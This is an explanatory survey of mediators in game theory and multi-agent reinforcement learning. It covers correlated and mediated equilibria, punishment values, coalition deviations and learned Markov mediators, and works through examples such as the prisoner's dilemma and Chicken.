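# Mediators that maximise social welfare among self-interested learning agents

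## Games, self-interested learners and the job of a mediator

In game theory, a mediator is a trusted third party that helps players with separate interests reach a better outcome than they would on their own. It can recommend actions to them, act for those who let it, or pay them according to a rule. The idea goes back at least to 1974, when Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium, an arrangement in which a device privately suggests a move to each player and nobody gains by disobeying. Game theorists usually work out the mediator's rule by hand, for games whose payoffs they know. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, nobody knows the best rule in advance, so the mediator has to learn it while the players are still learning.

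### Games, equilibrium and welfare

A game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or to defect without seeing the other's choice. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used these payoffs (the row player's comes first):

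| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | −5, 7 |
| Defect | 7, −5 | 0, 0 |

The row player earns 5 more by defecting, whatever the column player does. It gets 7 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −5 against a defector. Cooperating always adds 7 to the other player's payoff. Each player is therefore choosing whether to give up 5 so that the other gains 7, and a player that cares only about its own payoff will defect.

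A strategy is a rule for choosing an action, possibly at random. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can raise its expected payoff by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, but it gives the lowest social welfare, which is the sum of all players' expected payoffs. Social welfare is 4 when both players cooperate, 2 when one defects and 0 when both defect.

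Other games do have good equilibria. Suppose two players earn 10 each if they pick the same one of two options, and nothing if they pick differently. Both picking the first option is an equilibrium, and so is both picking the second. A third equilibrium is for each player to toss a coin. Each then earns only 5 on average, but neither can do better by changing strategy alone. So self-interest can lead to a bad outcome either because the game has no good equilibrium or because the players don't reach one. A mediator can help in both cases. It has to change the game in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the matching game it only needs to name an option for both players to pick.

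### Markov games

In traffic, each move changes the situation in which everyone makes the next one, so a single table of payoffs cannot describe it. Such cases are usually modelled as a Markov game, which has a set of agents, a set of states and a set of actions for each agent. At every time step, each agent receives an observation, which may reveal only part of the state, and picks an action. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and all the agents' actions. Each agent also receives its own reward. For cars at a junction, the state is the position and speed of every car, an observation is what one car's sensors detect, the actions are braking and accelerating, and the reward might be minus one for every second of delay.

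A policy, written π, tells an agent with what probability to take each action after each observation. The agent's return is the sum of its rewards from now on, with later ones discounted:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that lies ten steps ahead counts for about 0.35. The value of an observation is the return an agent can expect from there on if every agent follows its current policy. The word "every" matters, because one agent's value can fall when another agent changes its policy, although the first has done nothing differently.

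Nash equilibrium and social welfare carry over, with policies in place of strategies and expected returns in place of payoffs. The prisoner's dilemma is a special case with one state and one time step.

### Where selfish learners end up

The simplest way to train agents in a Markov game is to let each learn independently, treating the others as part of its environment. In the experiments of Ivanov and colleagues, each agent has two neural networks, an actor that holds the policy and a critic that estimates values, and both learn only from that agent's experience. After each step, the agent compares the reward plus the discounted value of the new observation with what the critic had predicted. If the total is higher than the prediction, the agent makes the action more likely, and if it is lower, less likely.

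Suppose two such learners start the prisoner's dilemma by each cooperating with probability 0.5, which gives each an expected payoff of 1. Defecting earns 5 more than cooperating whatever the other agent does, so on average every update moves both agents towards defection. Each update improves an agent's own expected payoff if the other's behaviour stays the same, but once both defect, each gets 0. When Ivanov and colleagues trained a pair without a mediator, the agents ended up cooperating with probabilities 0.004 and 0.001.

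Players who meet repeatedly can reward and punish each other. Tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move, can sustain cooperation in the repeated game, but mutual cooperation is only one of many equilibrium outcomes and is hard to reach. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) describes learners that could see the previous pair of moves and began from mutual cooperation, the most favourable start. Cooperation emerged robustly only when the payoffs removed the dilemma by making cooperation the better move regardless.

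More recently, in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) simulated 2,500 selfish learners, each playing the repeated dilemma against all the others. Each learner's strategy consists of two probabilities, one of cooperating after the other player cooperated and one of cooperating after it defected. Each learner keeps adjusting both in the direction that most quickly raises its own average payoff. When all learn at the same speed, the population converges to unconditional defection. When their speeds differ widely, it converges to a generous form of tit-for-tat with nearly optimal payoffs. This happens because, although all the learners become less forgiving early on, some slow ones still tend to return cooperation when that phase ends, which makes cooperating profitable for the rest.

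So selfish learners can cooperate, but it would be rash to rely on it. Results were mixed in populations of ten. Adding random noise to the updates restored cooperation in a large population, but an isolated pair still fell into mutual defection. Cooperation also became rarer as the ratio of its benefit to its cost fell. The main simulations used a ratio of 2, while the ratio in the table above is 7 to 5, or 1.4.

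Theorists often describe a learner by what it achieves and leave open how it updates. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, defines regret as the average payoff per round that the best single action would have earned against the others' actual moves, minus the average the learner did earn. A no-regret learner's regret shrinks to zero or below as the number of rounds grows, whatever the others do. One example is the exponential weights algorithm, which picks each action with probability proportional to a weight that grows with the action's past payoffs. With k actions and payoffs that span a range h, its expected regret after n rounds is at most 2h√(ln k / n).

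For the prisoner's dilemma above, k is 2 and h is 12, so after 10,000 rounds the bound is about 0.2. In hindsight, each cooperative move earned 5 less than defecting would have, so a learner within the bound can have cooperated in no more than about 4% of rounds. This calculation holds the other player's moves fixed and therefore ignores the retaliation that switching to defection would have provoked. Two players who kept each other cooperating for ever by tit-for-tat would each have a regret of 5 per round, so low regret rules out the behaviour that would make both players better off.

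In other games no-regret learners may do well or badly. Hartline gives a proof that joint play has no regret exactly when the record of play is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The proof uses a hypothetical mediator, which draws a past round at random and recommends to each player the move it made in that round. No player would do better by committing in advance to a fixed action. Players who cycle through the same moves forever can satisfy this condition, so play need not settle down. A game can have many such equilibria, with very different welfare, and the theorem does not determine which of them the learners reach. *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria* (2023) describes a partial guarantee, due to Tim Roughgarden, that no-regret learners in the long run secure, on average, at least a certain fraction of the best possible welfare. The fraction depends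 on the game, and in the prisoner's dilemma it can only be zero. *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning* (2024) studies how many rounds no-regret players need to reach an equilibrium close to the optimum.

### Two goals that are easy to confuse

When learners do badly, a designer might want the largest possible sum of rewards, which Ivanov and colleagues call unconditional cooperation, or the largest sum among outcomes that no agent wants to leave, which they call conditional cooperation. They criticise most work on multi-agent reinforcement learning for treating the two as one problem.

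Unconditional cooperation is much easier to train, because the designer can replace each agent's reward with the sum of all agents' rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player then receives 4 if both cooperate, 2 if one does and 0 if neither does, so cooperating adds 2 to a player's reward whatever the other player chooses. This removes the dilemma, but only because the players no longer have separate interests. In Ivanov and colleagues' view, it makes the setting more cooperative and leaves open whether self-interested agents would cooperate.

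One reason this matters even when welfare is high is that cooperative agents can be exploited. A single agent that still pursues its own reward among agents that always cooperate gets 7 in every encounter, while its partners lose 5. A related technique, giving all agents the same neural network, has a similar weakness. These agents learn not to exploit others because the others share their network and would exploit them in return, but this no longer holds once an agent with a different network joins the group.

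The other answer is that the agents serve people who have interests of their own. A manufacturer can give a self-driving car any reward it likes, but that does not change what the passengers want. A passenger whose car gives way at every junction for the common good has a reason to buy one that does not. Ivanov and colleagues make the same point about auctions. An auctioneer cannot just ask bidders what the item is worth to them and give it for free to whoever names the highest number, because the bidders would have no reason to answer truthfully.

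These arguments are convincing where agents answer to different people or where outsiders can join. They have little force where one organisation owns all the agents and controls who takes part, as with a fleet of robots in a single warehouse. There the separate rewards are just a way to work out which robot contributed what, and Ivanov and colleagues accept that ignoring equilibrium makes sense in such a case. The unconstrained optimum is still a useful benchmark, because its distance from the best equilibrium measures how much welfare is lost to the agents' freedom to leave, which is all of it in the unmediated prisoner's dilemma.

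The conditional goal is harder to verify than it may look. In an equilibrium, no agent can gain by deviating, but training rules out only the profitable deviations that the learners happened to find. So it seems too strong to say, as Ivanov and colleagues do, that whatever behaviour emerges from their selfish agents is by design an equilibrium.

A designer can pursue the goal in two ways. The first is to steer the learners towards good equilibria that the game already has. Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness does this by having an agent choose its updates to shape how its opponent learns. It can discover tit-for-tat, but Ivanov and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that it applied only to two players and needed access to the opponent's parameters, performing worse when it had to estimate them. The second way is to change the game so that a good outcome becomes an equilibrium.

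### What a mediator can do

A mediator can serve either purpose. A routing app, for example, can recommend routes that drivers are free to ignore, choose routes for self-driving cars whose owners have delegated the choice to it, and offer credits or charge tolls that depend on the road taken.

Researchers have studied all three in traffic. *Routing Mediators* (Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, 2007) examines mediators that play on behalf of any agents that delegate to them. If all the agents delegate and none can gain by withdrawing alone, the result is a mediated equilibrium. *Inducing Approximately Optimal Flow Using Truthful Mediators* (2015) combines suggested routes with tolls, for drivers who may ignore the suggestion or misreport their intended trip. Since no app is used by every driver, *A Simple, Fast, and Safe Mediator for Congestion Management* (Ikegami, Okumura and Yoshikawa, 2020) aims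 for a mediator that performs well when only some drivers use it. A Markov mediator is a delegating mediator that learns its own policy inside a Markov game.

A navigation app can make the average trip longer by sharing what it knows about the roads. *Implementing the Wisdom of Waze* (Vasserman, Feldman and Hassidim, 2015) gives a simple example. A thousand drivers can take either of two roads. On a clear road the trip takes x/1000 hours, where x is the number of drivers on it. Each road has an accident with probability p, and the trip then takes one hour however many drivers are on it. Drivers who know nothing about accidents split evenly, and the average trip takes p² + 3p(1 − p)/2 + (1 − p)²/2 hours. If the app sends each driver to the road that is best for that driver, the average rises to p² + 2p(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2, because when only one road has an accident, everyone takes the other,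 which then also takes an hour. For p = 0.2, the average rises from 36 minutes to about 41.

An even split is best whichever roads have accidents. The app can achieve this by proposing a road to each driver at random, and the drivers have no reason to disobey because they learn nothing from a random proposal about where the accidents are.

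## What a mediator can achieve by recommending and by acting

A mediator that only recommends actions is limited to proposals that the players would choose to follow, and Aumann's correlated equilibrium gives the exact condition for this. A mediator that acts for the players who delegate to it has a looser condition to meet, so it can achieve at least as much welfare and often more.

### Advice that nobody gains by ignoring

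The mediator draws a joint action, meaning one action for every player, from a probability distribution μ that all the players know. It tells each player its own part of the draw and nothing about the rest. Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2012), in *On the Value of Correlation*, give Aumann's condition in this form: μ is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player i, every action sᵢ that the mediator might recommend to i, and every alternative tᵢ,

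Σ μ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) · [uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0

Here uᵢ is player i's payoff, and the sum runs over all combinations s₋ᵢ of the other players' actions. After hearing its recommendation, player i can rule out every draw in which the mediator would have told it something else. The remaining entries of μ determine how likely each combination of the others' actions now is. The inequality requires that, if the others obey, player i's expected payoff from obeying is at least as high as from switching to tᵢ. There is one such inequality for every pair of actions of every player.

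Take the game of Chicken, in which two drivers reach a narrow bridge from opposite ends and each can yield or go:

| | Yield | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Go | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has two equilibria in which one driver goes and the other yields, and welfare in both is 9. In a third equilibrium, each driver yields with probability 2/3. Each driver's expected payoff is then 14/3 from either action, so expected welfare is 28/3, or about 9.3. Welfare is highest, at 12, when both drivers yield, but each would then rather go and earn 7.

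Suppose that half of the time a mediator recommends that both drivers yield, a quarter of the time that only the row driver yields, and a quarter of the time that only the column driver yields. A driver that hears "go" knows that the other has heard "yield", so it earns 7 by going and would earn only 6 by yielding. When a driver hears "yield", the probability that the other has also heard "yield" is 2/3. Obeying then earns 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 2 = 14/3, and going earns 2/3 × 7 = 14/3, so the driver has no reason to disobey. Welfare rises to 10.5.

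No other recommendations do better. Let a be the probability that both drivers yield, b that only the row driver yields, and c that only the column driver does. The row driver obeys "yield" only if 6a + 2b ≥ 7a, so a ≤ 2b, and likewise a ≤ 2c. Adding these inequalities gives a ≤ b + c. Since a + b + c ≤ 1, a is at most 1/2, and welfare, which is 12a + 9(b + c), is at most 9 + 3a and therefore at most 10.5.

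The advice works only because it is private. If the mediator announced both recommendations, a driver who heard that both should yield would go. The drivers would follow a public announcement only if it named a Nash equilibrium, so welfare could not exceed 28/3.

The obedience inequalities and welfare are both linear in μ, so solving a linear programme gives the welfare-maximising correlated equilibrium of any finite game. But the programme needs one variable for every joint action, so it grows quickly with the number of players.

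In the prisoner's dilemma the programme has only one feasible solution. Cooperating earns a player 5 less than defecting whatever the other player does, so the obedience inequality for the recommendation "cooperate" requires −5 times the probability of that recommendation to be at least 0, which means the probability must be zero. No player follows advice to take a strictly dominated action, however the mediator correlates it with the advice to others, so welfare stays at 0.

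### What correlation is worth

Ashlagi and colleagues measured the power of recommendations with two ratios, for games without negative payoffs. The mediation value is the welfare of the best correlated equilibrium divided by that of the best Nash equilibrium, including those in which players randomise. The enforcement value is the highest welfare of any joint action divided by that of the best correlated equilibrium. It measures how much welfare is lost because the mediator cannot give orders. In Chicken, the mediation value is 10.5 ÷ (28/3) = 1.125, and the enforcement value is 12 ÷ 10.5, or about 1.14.

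With two players and two actions each, the mediation value never exceeds 4/3. Ashlagi and colleagues approach this limit with a family of games similar to Chicken, where the best Nash equilibrium gives x + 1 and the best correlated equilibrium gives 4x/3, by making x ever larger. Once one player has a third action, or a third player joins, the mediation value has no upper limit. The enforcement value has no upper limit even in games with two players and two actions each. If mutual defection in a prisoner's dilemma gives each player 1 and mutual cooperation gives each player X, the enforcement value is X, which can be any number above 1. The enforcement value is also unbounded among three-player games in which nobody has a strictly dominant action, so dominance is not the only cause of large enforcement values.

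These results concern the most extreme game in each class and don't indicate the value for a typical one. The results on simple congestion games are more useful for traffic or computing. In these games, each player picks one facility and gets a payoff that depends on how many others picked the same one. If there are two players and no facility's payoff rises with the number of players who pick it, the mediation value is 1, so correlation adds no welfare. With three players, the value is again unbounded, but for two facilities whose payoffs decline linearly, it is at most (√5 + 1)/2, about 1.62.

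In one of their examples, three players choose between two machines. The first machine pays 24 to a lone user, 12 each to two users and nothing to three, while the second always pays 8 to each user. The best Nash equilibrium puts two players on the first machine, for a welfare of 32. The optimum is 40, with one player on the first machine and two on the second, but then either of those two would gain by moving. The mediator can pick at random among the six allocations in which the players do not all use the same machine. A player sent to the second machine would earn nothing by switching if both others are on the first, which has probability 1/3, and 12 otherwise. Switching would therefore earn it 8 on average, the same as obeying. Average welfare is 36, the highest that any correlated equilibrium achieves.

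Sometimes correlation alone is enough to reach the optimum. Ashlagi and colleagues describe six players and two identical machines. Each machine gives each of its users a payoff of 1.5, 1, 4, 4.5, 4.5 or 3 when it has one, two, three, four, five or six users, respectively. One of the optimal allocations puts five players on one machine and one on the other, for a total of 24. It fails as a fixed plan because the lone player gets 1.5 and could get 3 by joining the rest. But if the mediator chooses the lone player and its machine at random, each player knows only which machine to use, and has a five in six chance of being among the five. Following the recommendation then gives an average payoff of 4, while switching gives about 1.3. The only Nash equilibrium without randomisation puts all six players on one machine, for a total of 18.

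### Acting for those who delegate

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009), in *Strong mediated equilibrium*, studied a mediator that makes moves for the players who delegate to it. As Ivanov and colleagues restate the model, the mediator has a set of messages for each player. Players delegate by sending a message, and those who send none play for themselves. The mediator has a joint strategy for every possible coalition of delegating players. This strategy may depend on the messages the members sent, and it can be random and correlate their moves. A player who delegates cannot then choose a different move.

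The minimal mediator accepts only one message, in effect "act for me". Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that it can implement any mediated equilibrium that a mediator with more messages can. It can act as though it had received the messages that players would send the other mediator in equilibrium. A player who withdraws faces the same response as under the other mediator, and nobody can deviate by sending a different message. Richer messages become useful when players know something that the mediator does not.

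In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator can cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate, and defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. This adds a row and a column to the game:

| | Cooperate | Defect | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | −5, 7 | −5, 7 |
| Defect | 7, −5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Delegate | 7, −5 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both players delegate, each gets 2. A player who withdraws alone faces a defector and gets at most 0, so the highest possible welfare, 4, is now an equilibrium outcome. Delegating is also weakly dominant, because it beats cooperating whatever the other player does, does as well as defecting against a player who cooperates or defects, and does better than defecting against one who delegates.

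The mediator must cooperate only when both players delegate. If it cooperated for anyone who delegated, delegating would be the same as cooperating, and defecting would again earn 5 more than delegating.

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, however, because a player who faces a defector gets 0 whether it defects or delegates. Every Nash equilibrium of any game likewise remains an equilibrium if the mediator cannot see the moves of players outside the coalition. When only one player delegates, the mediator can only make moves that the player could have made itself, and in a Nash equilibrium none of those moves would improve its payoff. Such a mediator can therefore add good equilibria but cannot remove bad ones. For selfish learners in the prisoner's dilemma, the advantage of delegating over defecting is 2q, where q is the probability that the other player delegates, so they have no reason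 to move away from defection when q is zero.

### The punishment value

The threat to defect is what makes both players delegate, and in other games too the mediator's reach depends on what it can threaten. Suppose every player except i delegates. The mediator controls all the moves but one, and can choose them jointly so that even i's best reply earns as little as possible. What i still earns is its punishment value:

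vᵢ = min_σ max_aᵢ uᵢ(aᵢ, σ)

where σ is a joint strategy of the other players, possibly random, and aᵢ is an action of player i. A distribution μ over joint actions can be the outcome of a mediated equilibrium exactly when it gives every player i an expected payoff of at least vᵢ.

The condition is sufficient because the mediator can draw from μ when everyone delegates and, when only i stays out, play the strategy that holds i to vᵢ. Nobody then gains by withdrawing. The mediator's play when two or more players stay out doesn't matter, since equilibrium only requires that no single player gains by withdrawing alone. The condition is also necessary. If i withdraws, the mediator must play some joint strategy for the others, and by definition i has a reply to it that earns at least vᵢ. So i would leave any arrangement that gave it less.

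The best mediated equilibrium can therefore be found with a simpler linear programme than the best correlated equilibrium. The programme maximises expected welfare over μ, subject to one constraint for each player i, that the player's expected payoff is at least vᵢ. The programme for correlated equilibrium has a constraint for every pair of a player's actions. The punishment values vᵢ can be computed with smaller linear programmes.

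In Chicken, the worst case for a driver is that the other goes. Its best reply is to yield and earn 2, so the punishment value is 2. Each driver gets 6 when both yield, which is more than 2, so the mediator can reach the full total payoff of 12. It yields for both if both delegate, and goes on behalf of a driver who delegates alone. Delegating to this mediator is risky, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma. A driver who delegates gets 0 if the other stays out and goes, but would have earned 2 by yielding on its own. In *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021) object to mediators that punish every withdrawal, since the punishment can greatly reduce the payoffs of the agents that delegate.

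Every correlated equilibrium meets the punishment-value condition, because a player who obeys earns at least as much as it would by playing any fixed action while the others play as usual. In *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues construct the corresponding mediator. It draws an action for each player from the correlated equilibrium and plays the actions assigned to those who delegated, whether or not the others did.

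Players delegate to a mediator that ignores withdrawals only if no fixed action would earn them more against the others' usual play, so the outcome must be a coarse correlated equilibrium. When each player has only two actions, coarse and ordinary correlated equilibria coincide. Such a mediator would therefore reach a welfare of 10.5 in Chicken and 0 in the prisoner's dilemma, no more than it could by recommending. In these games, the extra welfare comes entirely from how the mediator responds to a player who stays out, and binding the players who delegate adds nothing by itself.

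A mediator that sees what outsiders do before it moves can punish them more severely. Suppose two players each show a coin, and the first wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. A mediator that moves for the second player without seeing the first player's coin can hold the first player to an average of 0 by tossing the second player's coin. If it sees the first player's coin, it can show the opposite side every time and hold that player to −1. McAleer and colleagues' mediators have this information, since each agent submits an action along with its decision whether to delegate.

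Recommending mediators can also use threats if the game has many stages. In *Stochastic Games with General Payoff Functions* (2022), a mediator makes a recommendation to every player at each stage, and everyone can see afterwards whether the players obeyed. The paper constructs strategies in which the players follow the recommendations until one of them deviates, after which the others hold that player close to its punishment value. No player can then gain more than a small amount by deviating. But the players have to carry out the punishment themselves, when they might prefer not to. A delegating mediator's threat is more credible because players who have delegated have already given up that choice.

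### Symmetric games and unequal players

In a symmetric game, all players have the same actions, and if two players swap actions, they also swap payoffs, while everyone else's payoff stays the same. Chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and the games with identical users of machines are symmetric. Monderer and Tennenholtz showed that a mediator can always reach the highest possible welfare in such games.

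For withdrawals by a single player, the proof takes three steps:

1. Let W be the highest welfare that any joint action gives. If all n players delegate, the mediator takes a joint action that achieves W and assigns its parts to the players at random. Each player expects W/n.
2. Every finite symmetric game has a Nash equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy, possibly a random one, as John Nash proved in 1951. If one player withdraws, the mediator uses this strategy for each of the others.
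3. The player who withdrew can then do no better than to use the same strategy too. All n players would earn the same amount, and since their total cannot exceed W, the amount is at most W/n. Withdrawing does not pay.

The response in the second step is often milder than the harshest punishment. In Chicken, a driver who withdraws gets at most 14/3 instead of 2, which is still less than 6. In the game with three players and two machines, the mediator can reach 40, compared with 36 through recommendations.

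Davis and colleagues use the same technique in a case where recommendations achieve nothing. Each of n jobs must run on one of two machines. The first always takes slightly more than 1 minute. The second takes 1 minute if all n jobs use it and no time otherwise. The second machine is better for each job whatever the others do, so in every correlated equilibrium all the jobs use it and the total delay is n minutes. A mediator can send one job, chosen at random, to the first machine, which reduces the total to just over 1 minute. If a job withdraws, the mediator puts all the others on the second machine, and the job that withdrew waits at least a minute. However, the jobs must delegate before the draw, because the job chosen would rather withdraw than accept the slower machine.

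When the players are not interchangeable, it may be impossible to share the burden by assigning it at random. In another example from Davis and colleagues, a job of size 1 and a job of size 2.41 share two machines. Each job's delay is the total size of the jobs on its machine, multiplied by 3.83 if the machine is the slow one. Social cost is the sum of each job's delay multiplied by its size. It is lowest when the large job is on the fast machine and the small job is on the slow one, which gives 2.41 × 2.41 + 3.83, or about 9.66.

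The small job would wait 3.83 in that arrangement. If it withdraws, the worst the mediator can do is leave the large job on the fast machine, where the small job can join it and wait only 3.41, so the small job refuses. The mediator could compensate it by sometimes giving it the fast machine to itself, but in this example the total delay, weighted by job size, would then be about 11.66, the same as if both jobs always used the fast machine. The best mediated equilibrium therefore has about 1.21 times the weighted delay of the optimum. Davis and colleagues prove that this ratio is never higher with two jobs, two machines and delays proportional to load. For more than two jobs they could show only that it is at most about 2.62, and they left open whether it ever exceeds 1.21.

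How much a mediator can achieve in these games also depends on how delay responds to load and on how the designer measures welfare. If delay can rise with load in any way and jobs differ in size, the best mediated equilibrium is in the worst case no better than the best Nash equilibrium. If the designer cares only about the longest delay, the best Nash equilibrium is optimal, so a mediator cannot improve on it. If the designer adds up the delays without weighting them by job size, the gap between mediation and the optimum can grow without limit as the number of jobs increases, even when delay is proportional to load.

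### Players who withdraw together

So far the mediator has had to deter only one player at a time. In a strong equilibrium, which Aumann defined in 1959, no group of players can change strategies together in a way that makes every member better off. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is not a strong equilibrium, because both players would gain by cooperating. Strong equilibria are rare, and Tennenholtz, in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, presents mediators as a way to create them. A strong mediated equilibrium is a strong equilibrium of the game that includes the option to delegate. The prisoner's dilemma has one, because no joint move gives both players more than the 2 they get when both delegate.

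The counterpart for mediators that only recommend is strong correlated equilibrium, in which no group can gain by jointly disobeying. Moreno and Wooders studied deviations that a group plans before it hears the recommendations. Heller's *All-stage strong correlated equilibrium* shows that an arrangement immune to such deviations is also immune to deviations planned later, when the mediator gives its recommendations in several stages.

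A mediated equilibrium can give no player a reason to leave alone and still give two players a reason to leave together. Suppose three players compete for six coins. Each names a partner and a division of the coins, and if two players name each other and the same division, they take the coins and the third gets nothing. A mediator can match two players at random and split the coins evenly, which gives each player 2 on average. A player who leaves alone gets nothing, because the mediator pairs the other two, but two players who leave together can take 3 each. No other arrangement prevents this kind of joint departure. The three expected payoffs add up to at most 6, so the two lowest add up to at most 4, and those two players can always find a division in whole coins that gives both of them more.

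Tennenholtz reports two results on when mediators can prevent this. Every symmetric game that is balanced has a strong mediated equilibrium with the highest possible welfare. A game is balanced if it has a non-empty core, meaning at least one outcome that no group can improve on by its own efforts. In a symmetric game, this roughly means that no group can secure more per member than all the players together can. The coin game is not balanced, because two players can secure 3 each but all three together can secure only 2 each.

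The other result concerns k-strong mediated equilibria, which withstand deviations by groups of up to k players. One with the highest possible welfare exists in every symmetric game whose number of players is divisible by k!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. Otherwise, such an equilibrium may or may not exist. The result does not cover k = 2 in the coin game, which has three players, because 3 is not divisible by 2! = 2.

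Divisibility helps because it lets the proof for single withdrawals extend to groups. Suppose two players leave and n is even. The mediator treats the n players as n/2 teams of two, each of which tries to maximise the sum of its members' payoffs. The game between teams is also symmetric, so it has an equilibrium in which all the teams use the same joint strategy, and the mediator uses this strategy for every team still in the coalition. The pair that left can then earn at most 2W/n, a team's equal share of the total, so at least one of the two gets no more than the W/n it would have had by staying. The same argument works for any group size that divides n, and if n is divisible by k!, it is divisible by every number up to k. In the coin game, a departing pair leaves only one player behind, who cannot form a team to limit what the pair earns.

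Tennenholtz illustrates the result with the Israeli parliament, which has 120 members. Since 120 = 5!, every symmetric game among them has an optimal mediated equilibrium that no group of five or fewer can profitably leave. He adds that members cannot hand over their votes, so in practice they would have to commit to following the mediator's algorithm.

Better information can also make a mediator more robust to deviations by groups. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz compared routing mediators with different information and found a natural class that can make fair and efficient outcomes stable against such deviations in a very wide range of games.

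## The mediator as an extra agent in a Markov game

When a game is too complex for anyone to work out the mediator's rule in advance, Ivanov and colleagues make the mediator another learning agent with its own observations, reward and policy.

### The parts of a Markov mediator

As with Monderer and Tennenholtz's minimal mediator, an agent either delegates or plays for itself. For every non-empty coalition C, the Markov mediator has an observation function, which determines what it sees of the state, and a policy, which gives the probability of each joint action of the members. It also has a reward, the sum of the members' rewards:

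r_C = Σ rᵢ, summed over all agents i in C

The last part is the commitment window k, the number of time steps for which one act of delegation binds an agent.

The mediator's reward equals social welfare only when everyone delegates. With a smaller coalition, the reward leaves out any harm to the agents outside it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator therefore earns the most reward by defecting when one player delegates and cooperating when both do. This creates the threat that makes both players delegate, without anyone having to design it.

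With n agents there are 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions, which is 7 for three agents and more than 33 million for 25. Ivanov and colleagues therefore use a single neural network that takes the coalition as an input. Joint actions multiply just as fast, so in most of their games the network picks each member's action separately:

π_C = Π πᵢ(oᵢ, C), multiplied over all agents i in C

where oᵢ is agent i's observation. The price is that the mediator cannot coordinate its random choices. In the example of the jobs and two machines, the mediator had to send exactly one job, chosen at random, to the slower machine. If it instead sends each of ten jobs there independently with probability 1/10, it sends none at all about 35% of the time. It could always send the same job, but that job would withdraw.

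### One time step

With k = 1, a time step goes as follows:

1. Each agent receives its own observation.
2. All the agents choose at once. Each picks one of its ordinary actions or delegates, without knowing who else will delegate.
3. The agents that delegated form the coalition. The mediator learns who they are and chooses an action for each of them.
4. The environment carries out all the actions together, gives each agent its own reward and moves to the next state.

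The mediator acts after the outsiders have chosen but does not see their choices, so it cannot use the harsher punishments available to a mediator that sees those choices.

### What the mediator sees

In the formal definition, the mediator sees who is in the coalition and what each member observes. Ivanov and colleagues mention that it could instead see all the agents' observations or the full state. Their program gives the network less information than any of these. When the network picks an action for an agent, it receives only that agent's observation, the agent's index and the list of members, so it never combines different members' observations.

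A better-informed mediator gives agents an extra reason to delegate. Suppose a driver gains 10 by taking the open one of two roads and nothing by taking the blocked one, but doesn't know which is open. Choosing alone, the driver earns 5 on average. If another agent that has delegated can see the roads, a mediator that combines the agents' observations can send the driver down the open road and earn it 10. The mediator could then lower the driver's payoff by up to 5 to benefit other agents, for example by sending the driver on a detour that eases traffic, and the driver would still have no reason to leave.

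This only works if the agent that can see the roads has also delegated, so the incentive tends to be weakest when the coalition is small. A mediator that sees every agent's observations avoids this problem, but outsiders would have to share what they know with a mediator that may use it against them. If the mediator needs the full state, someone may also have to supply facts that no agent observes whenever it is in use. Extra knowledge gives agents no reason to delegate if the best policy ignores it, as in the two-road example of Vasserman and colleagues.

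All three choices leave out the past, except where the state records it. This matters because an agent may accept a loss now only in return for a later gain. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2022), in *Efficient Algorithms for Planning with Participation Constraints*, study a principal who chooses every action, while an agent quits as soon as its expected future payoff falls below zero. In one of their examples, chance picks one of two routes to the same state, where the principal must choose between its own preferred action and the agent's. On one route the agent quits unless it can expect its preferred action, while on the other it stays either way. A principal that remembers the route can take its own preferred action half of the time, for an average payoff of 1/2, but one that sees only the present state must always choose the agent's preferred action and earns 0.

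In *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the learned mediator does take some account of the past, because its observations include how well each agent has done so far. It tries to make the agents' returns fairer through its choice of leader.

### When an agent gains by delegating

Let Vᵢ(oᵢ | C) be the return that agent i can expect after observing oᵢ if the coalition is C. Ivanov and colleagues impose two conditions on the mediator, for every agent and every observation. The participation constraint, which they call incentive compatibility, is that a member does at least as well as it would outside:

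E[Vᵢ(oᵢ | C)] ≥ E[Vᵢ(oᵢ | C without i)], averaged over coalitions C that include i

The encouragement constraint is that an outsider does no better than it would by joining:

E[Vᵢ(oᵢ | C with i)] ≥ E[Vᵢ(oᵢ | C)], averaged over coalitions C that do not include i

The conditions use averages because an agent has to choose before it knows the coalition. How often each coalition occurs depends on the agents' current policies.

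These are in fact the same inequality. Let D be the set of other agents that delegate. Both constraints then become

E[Vᵢ(oᵢ | D with i)] ≥ E[Vᵢ(oᵢ | D)]

They could differ only if D were distributed differently when i delegates than when it stays out. But the agents choose at the same time, and i's choice depends only on oᵢ and chance, so given oᵢ it carries no information about what the others do. If an agent sometimes delegates and sometimes stays out after a given observation, the mediator therefore satisfies either both constraints for that agent or neither.

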